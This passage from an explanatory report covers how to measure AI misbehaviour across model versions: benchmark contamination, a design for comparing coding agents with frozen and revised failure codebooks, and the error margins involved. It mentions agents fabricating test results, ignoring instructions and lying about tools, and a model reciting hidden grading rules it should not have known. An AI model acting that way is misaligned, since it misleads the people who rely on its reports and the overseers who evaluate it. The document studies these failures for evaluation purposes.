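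Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This correction is deliberately severe. ERNIE had solved every HumanEval problem, but its corrected score was 3.66% because it had reproduced all but a few of them. The reversal shows how much of ERNIE's lead depends on leaked items, but it doesn't measure how capable ERNIE would be without them.

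Leaks can particularly distort comparisons between successive models, because the newer model has had more opportunity to see the test. Qin and colleagues found that in nine of 63 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden grading rules that were not in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in one task.

There is less evidence on safety tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten models that screen for harmful requests and reported a 57.2% drop in performance on newly written prompts. It suggests contamination as a possible cause, but the new prompts may simply have been harder.

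The table shows how a team could tell the three causes apart, although more than one may be at work.

| Cause of the lower rate | Known scenarios | New scenarios of the same kind | States hidden details of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Fewer failures | Fewer failures | No |
| Training on the known failures | Fewer failures | Little change | No |
| Leaked test items | Fewer failures | Little change | Sometimes |

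A model may have seen a test during training even if it doesn't recite details from it. Testing the model on new scenarios is a more dependable check, especially if they use material that did not exist when the developers trained it, but the scenarios stay new only until the next round of training. After Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws, OpenAI was concerned about contamination and built another test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026.

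### A design for comparing models

A team needs stable categories to follow a trend, but it also has to look for failures that only the new model shows. The coding team could do both as follows:

1. Fix a core of categories, such as fabricated test results and ignored instructions, whose definitions stay the same for every version of the agent.
2. Draw new scenarios from the usual source, without regard to which ones any agent has failed, and divide them into a discovery set and a confirmation set.
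3. Run both agents on all of them. Read equal numbers of discovery transcripts from each, add categories for any new failures, and freeze the revised codebook.
4. Have one version of the judge apply both the core definitions and the revised codebook to both agents' confirmation transcripts, after checking its error rates on each agent.
5. Report the core rates as the trend, and the rates under the revised codebook as the comparison between the two agents.

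Suppose the counts give these shares of runs with at least one failure:

| | Original codebook | Revised codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 12% | 13% |
| New agent | 8% | 14% |

If the team used only the original codebook, it would report an improvement of four percentage points and miss the failures specific to the new agent. If it compared the old agent's published 12% with the new agent's 14%, it would report a decline of two points, half of which comes from the change of codebook. Under the revised codebook, the new agent is one point worse than the old one, which may be within the margin of error, and the kinds of failure have changed.

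Using the same scenarios for both agents also makes the comparison more precise. With 500 scenarios, one run each and the Beta distribution used earlier, the 95% margin around the difference between two identical agents is 3.0 points, compared with 3.7 if each agent has its own scenarios. Rates collected at different times are less reliable. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, although changes to system prompts make that result harder to interpret.

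Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used much of this design. They randomly sampled about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had five successive OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each. One judge then applied the same 19 categories to all five models. Within each category, the models' ranking correlated with their ranking in real use at 0.57 on average. For the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors in the predicted rates were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A team testing a coding agent therefore needs a sample of recent agent tasks instead of old chats.

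The old model also has to stay the same. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it published before. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for panels of models with locked versions that researchers can follow over time. If the developer has retired the old agent, the team can apply the revised codebook to the agent's stored transcripts, provided they came from unselected scenarios and were not used to define the original categories.

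A core test stops being informative once every model passes it. For this reason, OpenAI announced in the GPT-5 system card that it would replace its standard test of disallowed content with a harder one. Publishing results from both tests for a while, as OpenAI did in that card, lets readers connect the two series. But if the developer builds the new test from the current model's failures, that model's score will be artificially bad, and the next release will probably look better by comparison.

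The coding team can keep its 20 failed scenarios as a checklist of known problems to recheck before each release, with the results left out of the trend. It can also use them to estimate the overall failure rate if it samples the scenarios that passed as well. Failed scenarios made up 10% of the original 200, so the estimate is 0.1 times the new failure rate on those plus 0.9 times the rate on a random sample of the others. For the equally unsafe agent with unrelated weaknesses, this gives 10% (0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 10%), the same as for the old agent when rerun (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 6.7%). This method is only slightly more precise than sampling all the scenarios at random. With all 20 failed scenarios and 60 of the others, the 95% margin of error for the old agent's rate would be about 6.1 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for 80 scenarios chosen at random.
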